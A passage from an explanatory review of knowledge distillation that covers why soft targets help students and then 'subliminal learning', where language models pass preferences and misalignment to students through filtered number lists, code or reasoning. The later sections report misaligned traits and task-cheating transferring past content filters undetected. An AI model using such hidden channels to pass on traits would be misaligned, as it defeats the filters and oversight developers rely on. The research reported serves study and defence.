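Yuan and colleagues made targets by hand, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99, splitting the rest equally among the other classes and softening the result at a temperature of 20 or more. At 20, the correct class ends up with about 1.6% and each wrong class with about 1.0%. They also reversed the usual roles by using MobileNetV2 to teach the stronger ResNet-18, whose accuracy rose from 75.87% to 77.28%. They concluded that regularization matters at least as much as similarities between classes.

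The one-pass teacher is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because 15% accuracy is fifteen times what guessing would achieve with 100 classes. The teacher may already have learned to separate animals from vehicles, for example. The hand-made targets are better evidence because they can't contain information about which classes are similar. However, they helped MobileNetV2 far more than ordinary label smoothing, which also lacks that information, so the benefit depends heavily on how the smoothing is done.

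Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the comparison with different amounts of data. They trained the teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and students of the same design on between 2% and 100% of it. The smoothed targets spread probability evenly over the wrong classes.

| Share of the data | Accuracy with hard targets (%) | Gain from smoothing (points) | Gain from distillation (points) |
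|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44 | 0.48 | 9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36 | 0.38 | 25.46 |
| 40% | 65.66 | 0.60 | 8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42 | 0.47 | 2.12 |

The large gains in the upper rows are partly due to the teacher having learned from pictures the student never received, as in the speech experiment with 3% of the data. The last row is a fairer test of the regularization account, because teacher and student had the same pictures. Even there, smoothing produced less than a quarter of the gain from distillation. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that distillation can't be understood as label smoothing. Their results rule out smoothing as a general explanation, but they don't explain why the hand-made targets did so well in the earlier experiment, which used other networks and settings.

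### A more accurate teacher that teaches worse

Training the teacher with label smoothing harms distillation. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, noticed this when they tried to repeat the digit experiment. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%.

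Müller and colleagues found the cause in the last hidden layer. The weights from this layer to each output unit act as a template for that class, and the logit measures roughly how close the activations are to the template. Label smoothing pushes the activations for a training picture towards the template of the correct class and makes them equally distant from all the other templates. Pictures of the same class therefore form a tight cluster. A network trained with hard targets on two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench, placed some poodles nearer to the tench than others, but label smoothing almost erased these differences.

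As a result, a digit teacher gives nearly the same soft target to a 2 that looks like a 3 and a 2 that looks like a 7. It can still classify both correctly, but its soft targets carry little information beyond the label. Müller and colleagues estimated how much information the difference between two logits carried about which training picture the network had received. Late in training, the estimate approached one bit, which is only enough to identify the class.

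The two digit teachers differed in dropout as well as in label smoothing, so that comparison alone can't isolate the cause. Müller and colleagues also varied the amount of smoothing on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of a teacher trained on hard targets did better than both.

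This result refines the similarity account. A useful teacher conveys both that otters generally look like beavers and how much a particular otter looks like one. The general resemblances can be partly found without a teacher, by counting which classes an ordinary network confuses. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compares such counts with a teacher's average soft targets and finds an overlap of about 0.38, where 1 means they match exactly.

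### Soft targets as estimates of true probabilities

Suppose that 70% of the pictures that look exactly like a certain blurred photograph show a cat and 30% show a dog. A hard target records only one of these classes. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, argue that the ideal soft target would give the true probabilities, here 0.7 and 0.3, and that the better a teacher estimates them, the more it helps the student.

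The benefit is a less noisy loss. If a student predicts 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" for this photograph, its loss is 0.36 when the label is "cat" and 1.20 when it is "dog". The average is 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.39. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.61. Menon and colleagues prove in general that such targets leave the expected loss unchanged and never increase its variance. The variance stays the same only if, for each picture, one label is certain or the student's loss is equal for all possible labels. A student that minimises a less noisy loss should do better on new examples, because what it learns depends less on chance in the labels.

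Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities. If p is the teacher's soft target, p* the vector of true probabilities and n the number of examples, Menon and colleagues show that

E[(distilled loss − true expected loss)²] ≤ V/n + c · (E‖p − p*‖)²

Here V is the variance of the distilled loss across examples, and c is a constant. More examples reduce the first term but not the second, which depends on the teacher's errors. The teacher's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, because a teacher can rank the correct class first and still give it far too high a probability.

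Menon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with teachers of 8 to 56 layers and an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the quality of their probabilities declined beyond 14 layers. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. Menon and colleagues also built artificial teachers that were equally accurate but distorted the true probabilities to different degrees, and the student did best when the probabilities were undistorted.

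Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right, but the usual measure of it covers only the top answer. A teacher may be right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9 and still give every wrong class the same probability. Its estimates for those classes would then be poor, and the second term of the formula includes them. This could explain the account's apparent conflict with the results on label smoothing, which arises because Müller and colleagues found that smoothing improves calibration.

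*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) raises a different objection, that the lower variance doesn't explain why minimising the distilled loss should improve accuracy. Loss can improve without accuracy improving, although the two improved together in at least one case in the experiments with artificial teachers. More recent support comes from *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), which reports tests of teachers that average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights and so tend to give better probabilities. These teachers produced better students than ordinary ones in all six pairs of networks. With ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, the student's accuracy was 76.28%, compared with 73.32% with an ordinary teacher. However, this averaging resembles using an ensemble, which may help students for another reason.

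### Several views of the same car

A network can recognise a car by its wheels, its headlights or its windows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call data with several such features multi-view. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, they use this idea to explain why a student can learn from an ensemble what it failed to learn from the labels.

In their simplest example, there are two classes with two features each, say wheels and headlights for cars, and eyes and ears for cats. Of the pictures, 80% show both features of their class and 20% show only one. Each picture also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, such as a headlight that looks slightly like a cat's eye. Training on hard targets then proceeds as follows:

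1. The network picks up one feature per class, depending on its random starting weights. This is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures: all those with both features and half of those with one.
2. Pictures that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect on the weights.
3. Too few pictures remain to teach the network the missing features, so it memorises them. It reaches 100% on the training pictures but only 90% on new ones.

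An ensemble of several such networks has all four features, because its members start from different weights and learn different features. For a typical picture of a car, its raw scores for "car" and "cat" are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, and the 0.1 comes from a headlight that resembles a cat's eye. A single network that recognises cats only by their ears would score the same picture 2 to 0. To match the 0.1, a student has to learn about cats' eyes too, even though it already classifies the picture correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li identify this small score as the dark knowledge in the ensemble's output.

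They prove a version of this for networks with two layers. If μ is roughly the share of pictures that show only one feature, a single network has an error rate of about 0.5μ, while the ensemble and its student each have at most 0.01μ. A student with a single teacher of the same design has at most 0.26μ. It gets some features from its own starting weights and others from the teacher, so it resembles an ensemble of two networks. Both networks in such an ensemble would lack the feature they need for about a quarter of the single-feature pictures. This could explain why born-again networks improved on teachers of the same design.

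Real networks show the same order, with smaller differences. For one version of ResNet on CIFAR-100, single networks averaged 76.38% accuracy, and an ensemble of ten reached 81.13%. A student of the ensemble reached 79.03%, and a student of a single network 78.12%. Allen-Zhu and Li also combined ten students of the ensemble and got 80.35%, no better than the original ensemble, which suggests that the students had already learned most of its features. When they used models that can only reweight a fixed set of features, the ensemble still beat its members, but distillation no longer transferred the improvement to the student. Distillation from ensembles therefore seems to require learning new features. The proof assumes simple artificial data, and the experiments don't show that every gain from distillation arises this way.

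### Students that disagree with their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a distilled student ends up with what its teacher knew. They measured how often the two give the same top answer, which is different from how often the student is right. For small networks and handwritten digits, agreement on test images exceeded 99% once the student had enough examples. For CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of five 56-layer ResNets as the teacher and one such network as the student, the best of many training methods achieved only 86% agreement.

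Lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap. Students with the same design as their teachers also disagreed with them, and larger students agreed with an ensemble barely more than smaller ones did. A shortage of examples wasn't the main cause either, since 20-layer students failed to match their teachers even on the training images, where agreement was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

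Stanton and colleagues traced the student's failure to match its teacher to gradient descent. A student of the teacher's design would match it perfectly if it had the same weights, so a solution exists. When they started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, training found that solution and agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% teacher weights or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial random weights didn't help, as agreement on test pictures was 77% with or without them.

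Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher and found that these students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Agreement is therefore limited evidence of copying, since two accurate networks agree on many pictures simply by both being right. For hard image tasks, there is little evidence that a student copies the function its teacher has learned. If knowledge is a mapping from inputs to outputs, as Hinton defines it, the student acquires only part of its teacher's knowledge.

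A student that only partly copies its teacher can still be useful. A born-again network can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it, and in one experiment with equal networks, extra training pictures increased agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble, closer agreement generally went with slightly higher accuracy, because the student had more to learn from it. A student and teacher that disagree on answers can also have similar internal workings. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the hidden activations of distilled students were more like the teacher's than those of students trained on labels, especially when data were scarce.

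### Evidence from language models

A language model predicts the next word or word fragment, and many continuations of a sentence may be reasonable. The true probabilities are therefore spread out even when the text contains no mistakes, which fits the account of Menon and colleagues. The same is true of time series forecasts. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that averaging the loss over the possible futures leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases the gradient's variance. This extends the earlier result from the loss to the gradient, which is used to update the weights.

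Fewer direct tests have been done on language. Furlanello and colleagues trained born-again language models on a standard collection of news text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perplexity fell from 80.05 to 76.97 for a small model and from 71.87 to 68.56 for a larger one, but only when the students also used hard targets. They suggest this is because the language teachers, unlike the image teachers, were far from perfect on their own training data. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on books and found that distillation beat ordinary training whenever the student had less text than the teacher. However, the teacher also has to process the text, and with two of the three teachers they tried, ordinary training used computation more efficiently.

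These experiments show that soft targets help language models, but none of them used shuffled targets. The results on label smoothing may also not carry over to language models. Müller and colleagues note that a translation model predicts only about 80% of the words in its training data correctly, so a student can also learn the teacher's errors, and it is unclear whether a teacher trained with label smoothing would then be worse.

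### Which accounts are compatible

*Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Intra-Class Contrastive Learning* (2025) described the theoretical analyses of dark knowledge as diverse and debated. Most of these accounts conflict only if each is taken to explain the whole gain from distillation. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, treats class similarity, smoothing and weighting by confidence as effects that can occur together.

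The probability account can include several of the other explanations. If a picture labelled "otter" could easily show a beaver, a good estimate gives "beaver" more probability than "bus", so a good teacher's estimates reflect similarities between classes. A good estimate also gives the top answer less probability when a picture is ambiguous, which reduces that picture's influence on training. Menon and colleagues treat label smoothing as a crude estimate that accepts some error in return for less variance. This would explain why evenly spread targets help a little and informative ones usually help more.

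The multi-view account covers a case that the probability account can't. If every picture has one certain label, the true probabilities are the hard targets, so replacing them with soft ones doesn't reduce the variance. Allen-Zhu and Li assume such data, yet their student still benefits from soft targets, because the ensemble's small scores for wrong classes make it learn features that it wouldn't learn from the labels alone. They also reject variance as the reason ensembles work, but they mean variance between trained networks, whereas Menon and colleagues mean variance in the student's loss. Both accounts can therefore be correct, the probability account for ambiguous examples and the multi-view account for clear ones that a network can recognise in several ways.

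Distillation must do more than regularize, because evenly spread targets contain no information about what a 3 looks like and could not have taught the digit student to recognise one. Similarities between classes can't explain the whole benefit either, because the born-again networks kept part of their gain after shuffling destroyed those similarities.

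## Language models that pass on a preference through lists of numbers

In the distillation experiments described so far, the teacher's outputs concerned the task the student had to learn. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used outputs unrelated to what the student learned. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They released their preprint in July 2025, and Nature published the work in April 2026.

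### The owl experiment and its controls

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Developers can change a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can also change it without further training by using a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message.

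The experiment has five steps:

1. Cloud and colleagues take a trained model, the base model, and add a system prompt about its love of owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and it replies with lists such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the system prompt.
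5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student receives only the numbers that the teacher wrote, not their probabilities, so every training label is a hard target. But thousands of lists together show roughly how probable each number was. Suppose the teacher writes 574 after 285 in 3% of cases and the base model does so in 2%. Only a large collection of lists would reveal this difference.

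Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the base model and with a second student, trained on lists that the base model generated without a system prompt. They needed the second student because fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change a model's favourite animal. For several animals and trees, the first student preferred the teacher's favourite more strongly than either comparison model did.

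Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a preference for cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available Alibaba model with about seven billion weights. The base model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time, and a student of an unprompted teacher 2.9% of the time. The student of the teacher prompted to prefer cats answered "cat" 91.1% of the time.

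### Misalignment, code and reasoning

A preference for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher, a model that gives harmful or hostile answers its developers would not want. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made it misaligned. They had it write lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student trained on the filtered lists still became misaligned.

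In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Traits also passed from teacher to student through code.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also transferred in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to train models that handle both text and pictures, then used a student to interpret the text instructions for an image generator. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often than it did with the original model, but a preference for a colour or style did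 not carry over. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student became the next teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it weakened only slowly along the chain.

### Searching the lists for the trait

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hints of the trait in the data. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and the student might pick up the hint. The researchers asked language models to classify the data by trait, and also put many examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could work out the trait without training. Neither method reliably detected the traits, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples themselves.

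In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an even stricter filter. Another language model flagged any list with a conceivable link to cats, such as one containing 24 (for whiskers), 18 (for the hours a cat sleeps) or 99 97 116 (the character codes that spell "cat"). Students trained on the remaining lists still acquired the preference.

The trait passes to some student models and not others, which is further evidence against hidden hints in the lists. Lists from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of several sizes on lists written by a Qwen teacher with seven billion weights. After training, the student of the same size answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0%. The student with 14 billion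 weights reached only 2.1%, up from 1.4%. If the lists contained a hint that depended on the meaning of the numbers, a larger model from the same family should have been able to use it.

Cloud and colleagues found one pair of different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, that did pass traits to each other. They think this happened because OpenAI developed both from the same saved set of weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also cites a report that ordinary prose can carry a trait between models with different designs. But prose can contain more real hints about the trait than numbers can, so that result is weaker evidence that the trait travels in a signal unrelated to the text's meaning.

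People can read every number in these lists without finding the preference. The lists are opaque in a way that the soft targets for handwritten digits were not, because what the lists convey depends on the weights of the model that reads them.

### Why a step toward the teacher carries the trait along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. The central argument is only a few lines long, and Zhang and Chen (2026) present it in a similar form in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

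Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. For any chosen inputs, let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight.

1. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting network's outputs by about JΔ.
2. The student has the starting weights, so JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Take half the squared length of this gap as the student's loss.
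3. The slope of this loss with respect to the student's weights is −JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ.
4. To compare this change with the teacher's, multiply the two lists of changes entry by entry and add up the products. This sum is their inner product:

Δ · δ = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a step size times a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move partly in the direction of the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the squared length is weighted, but the conclusion is the same.

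A network with two weights and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and training raises the teacher's w₁ to 1.2. On the input (3, 1), the teacher's output is 4.6 and the student's is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.18 and 0.06. On the input (−3, 1), the teacher's output is −2.6 and the student's is −2, so the student's weights change by 0.18 and −0.06. Both inputs move w₁ towards the teacher's value. The unwanted changes to w₂ have opposite signs, so they tend to cancel over many varied inputs.

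The argument also explains why the student acquires the teacher's trait as its weights move toward the teacher's. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss, so that Δ is −ε times the gradient of that loss. The student's step then changes the same loss by about −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖², so the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without seeing any examples of it.

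### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. If the teacher's change does not affect the outputs used to train the student, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing from them. This happens in the two-weight network when the input is (0, 1).

It also covers only one small step near the shared starting point. After that step, the student's weights and slopes are different, so later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen point out that a large change in the teacher can make this worse, because many different changes in the student's weights may then reproduce the same outputs. In their experiments, students improved at first as the teacher moved further from the starting point, then got worse.

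If the two networks start with different weights, the gap between their outputs reflects that difference as well as the teacher's training. The proof then no longer holds, which is consistent with the failures to pass on a preference between different language models.

The owl experiment falls outside the theorem in one respect, because a system prompt changes a teacher's outputs without changing its weights, so Δ is zero. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect with those too. In a test by Blank and colleagues, however, a fine-tuned teacher gave its student a weaker preference (19.2% for cats after nine passes through the data) than a prompted teacher did.

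### Learning digits from outputs that mean nothing

Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small digit classifier, where the theorem's assumptions are easier to meet. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their networks have two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, of which ten represent the digits and three have no assigned meaning.

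The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits with a loss that ignores the three extra outputs. Those outputs change anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher. It receives 60,000 images of random noise and learns only to match the teacher's probabilities for the three extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora then test it on real digits, using its ten digit outputs, which they never trained. It classifies 55% of the digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs range from 26% to 76%.

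The student can do this because its hidden layers have become more like the teacher's. Its weights into the ten digit outputs are still the ones that the teacher started with, so they partly fit the hidden features that the teacher developed. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on a network with one hidden layer:

| What the student trains | Starting weights | Accuracy on digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
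| All weights | Same as teacher | 75.2 |
| Hidden layer only | Same as teacher | 73.1 |
| Weights into the extra outputs only | Same as teacher | 8.4 |
| All weights | Different | 9.5 |

Adding extra outputs raised accuracy until there were about ten, after which it levelled off at around 83%. Random noise worked better than real images of digits. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the noise, which lets the student detect changes in more of the hidden layer.

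Kitkana and Arora used the experiment to check what happens after the first step. At each step, they compared the direction that most improves the student's match to the extra outputs with the direction that most improves its digit classification. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, agreement averaged only 0.0075 but was positive in 78% of steps. This small overlap added up over many steps to produce the whole effect. When they removed it from every step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

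The experiment extends the idea of dark knowledge. The student that recognised 3s without having seen one learned from its teacher's probabilities for "3", which carry information about the pictures, and it did not need to share the teacher's starting weights. Here the outputs do not correspond to any class. They carry information about how training changed the teacher's hidden layers, which a student can use only if it started from the same weights as the teacher. A teacher's outputs can therefore carry both information about classes, which many kinds of student can use, and traces of its weights, which only a closely related network can use.

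Developers rarely train a student on meaningless outputs, so Zhang and Chen tried a more ordinary arrangement. They trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student, which started from the weights the teacher had before this change, learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In a tiny network with four hidden units, it confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. Wider networks passed on less, and convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost nothing. In these networks, the digit outputs barely reflect the change that causes the confusion. (Simulated quantum networks, the main subject of the paper, passed on 95%.)

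### Low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that in language models the effect depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the trained weights as they are and learns a small correction to each table of weights:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the original table, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is the rank. A table of 3,584 by 3,584 contains about 12.8 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 has only 57,344 numbers to learn. Learning fewer numbers saves memory and computation, and the rank limits the correction to eight independent directions.

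Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models. Nief and colleagues tried many ranks with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of replies that named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
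| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

For each animal, the effect is strongest at a particular rank and fades at higher and lower ranks. With full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from prompted teachers with full fine-tuning in three open models. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the number lists either by learning the statistics of the numbers directly or by acquiring the teacher's preference, which produces the same statistics. It is still unclear why some ranks make the second solution more likely.

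The effect also depends on the system prompt. The student normally trains with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". The best owl student named owls in 21.4% of replies under this prompt, but in only 1.6% with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT and 1.0% with no prompt. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect vanished when they switched off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" alone, and that most of it remained when they applied the correction only at that word.

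A different prompt can also strengthen the effect. Wolf students that trained and answered under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in up to 97.9% of replies. The amount of transfer varied more with the particular lists the teacher wrote than with the randomness in the student's training.

These results show that the effect is fragile in open language models, but calling all subliminal learning an artifact goes too far, because the digit student trains all its weights without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method is undisclosed. The service may use LoRA, but Nief and colleagues could not test this.

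### Entangled tokens and diverging tokens

Rank and system prompt affect the strength of the transfer, but they don't explain how numbers can carry a preference for owls. In 2025 Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that they can because some tokens are entangled, meaning that a change in the logit of one also changes the logit of the other. A language model calculates the logits for tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand activations, so it can't set every logit independently. Raising the logit for "owl" also raises the logits for some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that prefers owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would also become more likely to write "owl".

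Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested this by leaving the entangled tokens out of the training data, and the preference still passed to the student. They traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next numbers. When they excluded these positions from the student's loss, the student no longer picked up the preference.

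The divergence account has the better evidence, but it only identifies where the signal is in the data and doesn't explain how the student turns it into a preference. Blank and colleagues also doubt that linked tokens could explain how well the preference generalises. When asked for its least favourite animal, the cat student never outputs "cat", which it might do if training had simply made that word more likely everywhere.

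### A vector that the student learns

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector by subtracting its average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the cat prompt, and the student's by subtracting its average activations before fine-tuning from those afterwards. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

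They then added the vector to the activations of a teacher with no cat prompt, and its lists passed on the preference. When they removed the vector from a teacher with the cat prompt, its lists passed on almost none of the preference. Cancelling the student's own vector removed more than half of the student's preference. The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not produce a preference when added directly, and these preferences did not pass to students either.

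This account brings prompted teachers closer to the case the theorem covers. Adding a fixed vector to the activations has the same effect as changing a layer's biases, so a system prompt that works like a steering vector resembles a small change in weights. The account would also explain why teacher and student need the same base model, since the same vector would affect another model's numbers differently. But it doesn't explain the digit experiment, where the student's accuracy stayed near 10% when Blank and colleagues trained only its biases.

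### Weight noise and gradients

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between an animal and certain numbers has any meaning in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026). They added random noise to the weights of a base model and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link came from something the model had learned, such as the saying that cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

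Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental connections in the weights play a key part. A student with the same connections can recover the preference from the numbers, but a person or another model can't. The test shows that noise can strengthen the effect, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that accidental connections cause the effect in models without added noise.

They also found that a steering vector doesn't describe what every student learned. When the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, the student learned a similar vector at the same layer. When the trait came from a system prompt, the student showed no such pattern, and training a single vector on the lists failed to reproduce the preference. This result conflicts with those of Blank and colleagues, who worked mainly with prompted teachers. The two groups used different models and calculated their vectors from different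 prompts, so the reason for the conflict is uncertain.

Hadley and Gultepe then looked for a way to detect the trait before any training. They ran the base model on the lists and calculated the average slope of its loss with respect to its activations. For lists from steered teachers, this slope pointed slightly towards the vector for the correct animal. The effect was clear in Gemma and less clear in Llama. They found no sign of the animal in the slope for lists from prompted teachers, or in the activations themselves in either model. Even the successful test needed a set of candidate animals, which someone checking unfamiliar data would not have.

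### When the student prefers something else

Most experiments test only whether the student acquires the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how each teacher changes its student's preferences for 30 answers, such as 30 colours or 30 cities. A teacher that prefers emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald".

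In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of them a related answer did. When one teacher preferred vermilion, its student's probability of answering "red" ended up about 50,000 times as high as a control student's, while the probability of "vermilion" rose by less than a fifth. Several shades of red had made similar gains during the first 50 training steps, and "red" pulled ahead only later.

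Zhao and Zhong also tested the proposed explanations against these patterns. They added the vector produced by the teacher's system prompt to an untrained student and measured which answers became more likely. The correlation between these results and the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations for measures based on entangled tokens were much lower, from −0.13 to 0.44.

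Zhao and Zhong found that related traits tend to change the numbers in similar ways, which is surprising if the numbers depend on accidents in the weights. Hadley and Gultepe argue that prompts about tigers and lions need not lead to similar lists. The two claims may be compatible. If "emerald" and "green" produce similar activations, even an arbitrary connection from activations to numbers could turn them into similar lists. Those lists would not contain anything that a person could recognise as green.

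### Disputes about the cause and about the risk

The disagreements over entangled tokens, divergence tokens, steering vectors and accidental connections are about how the effect arises, as is a disagreement over the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent fails to transfer a preference between language models, and that the student needs an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. All the groups observed transfer in at least some models, so these disputes don't cast doubt on the basic finding.

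How much the effect matters in practice depends on how often real training meets its conditions. Cloud and colleagues warn that a company could pass on an unwanted trait by training one model on another's outputs. For example, a model that cheats on its tasks could write harmless-looking reasoning that still teaches a student model to cheat. A shared base model is plausible inside a company that builds several versions from the same weights, but much less likely when a developer trains on text from a competitor's model.

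The LoRA results matter mainly for this practical dispute. If prompted preferences disappear with full fine-tuning, developers who update every weight face less risk from them. However, Nief and colleagues note that many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning can transfer traits such as talking like a pirate when the teacher has a strong steering vector, though at lower rates than LoRA. Results differ even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, while Hadley and Gultepe got its students to name the teacher's animal almost every time. Failing to find the effect with one set of training choices is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from it.

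### What a content filter can't remove

Developers often train a model on data written by another model, after filtering out whatever they don't want the new model to learn. This works for unwanted content that a reader or classifier can recognise. Subliminal learning shows that the filtered data can still pass on a trait, and a stricter filter of the same kind doesn't help if no single example contains anything objectionable.

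Changing the data without regard to its content can be more effective. Cloud and colleagues largely destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within each reply, and Schrodi and colleagues did so by paraphrasing. But the choice of paraphraser matters, because Blank and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that a model with a preference can pass it on by paraphrasing someone else's text, even when instructed to keep the meaning the same. The most direct precaution is to use a student with a different base model from the teacher's, though this isn't always practical.

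Other methods change how the student is trained or examine it afterwards. Liminal training keeps the student's output probabilities close to the base model's at first, then relaxes this restriction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that liminal training reduces the transfer of preferences through both numbers and written reasoning. But in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because the student caught up once the restriction eased. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance on its intended task. Amjith and colleagues examined students' weights after training and identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that never appeared in the generated images.

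## The image neuron that responds to both cats and cars

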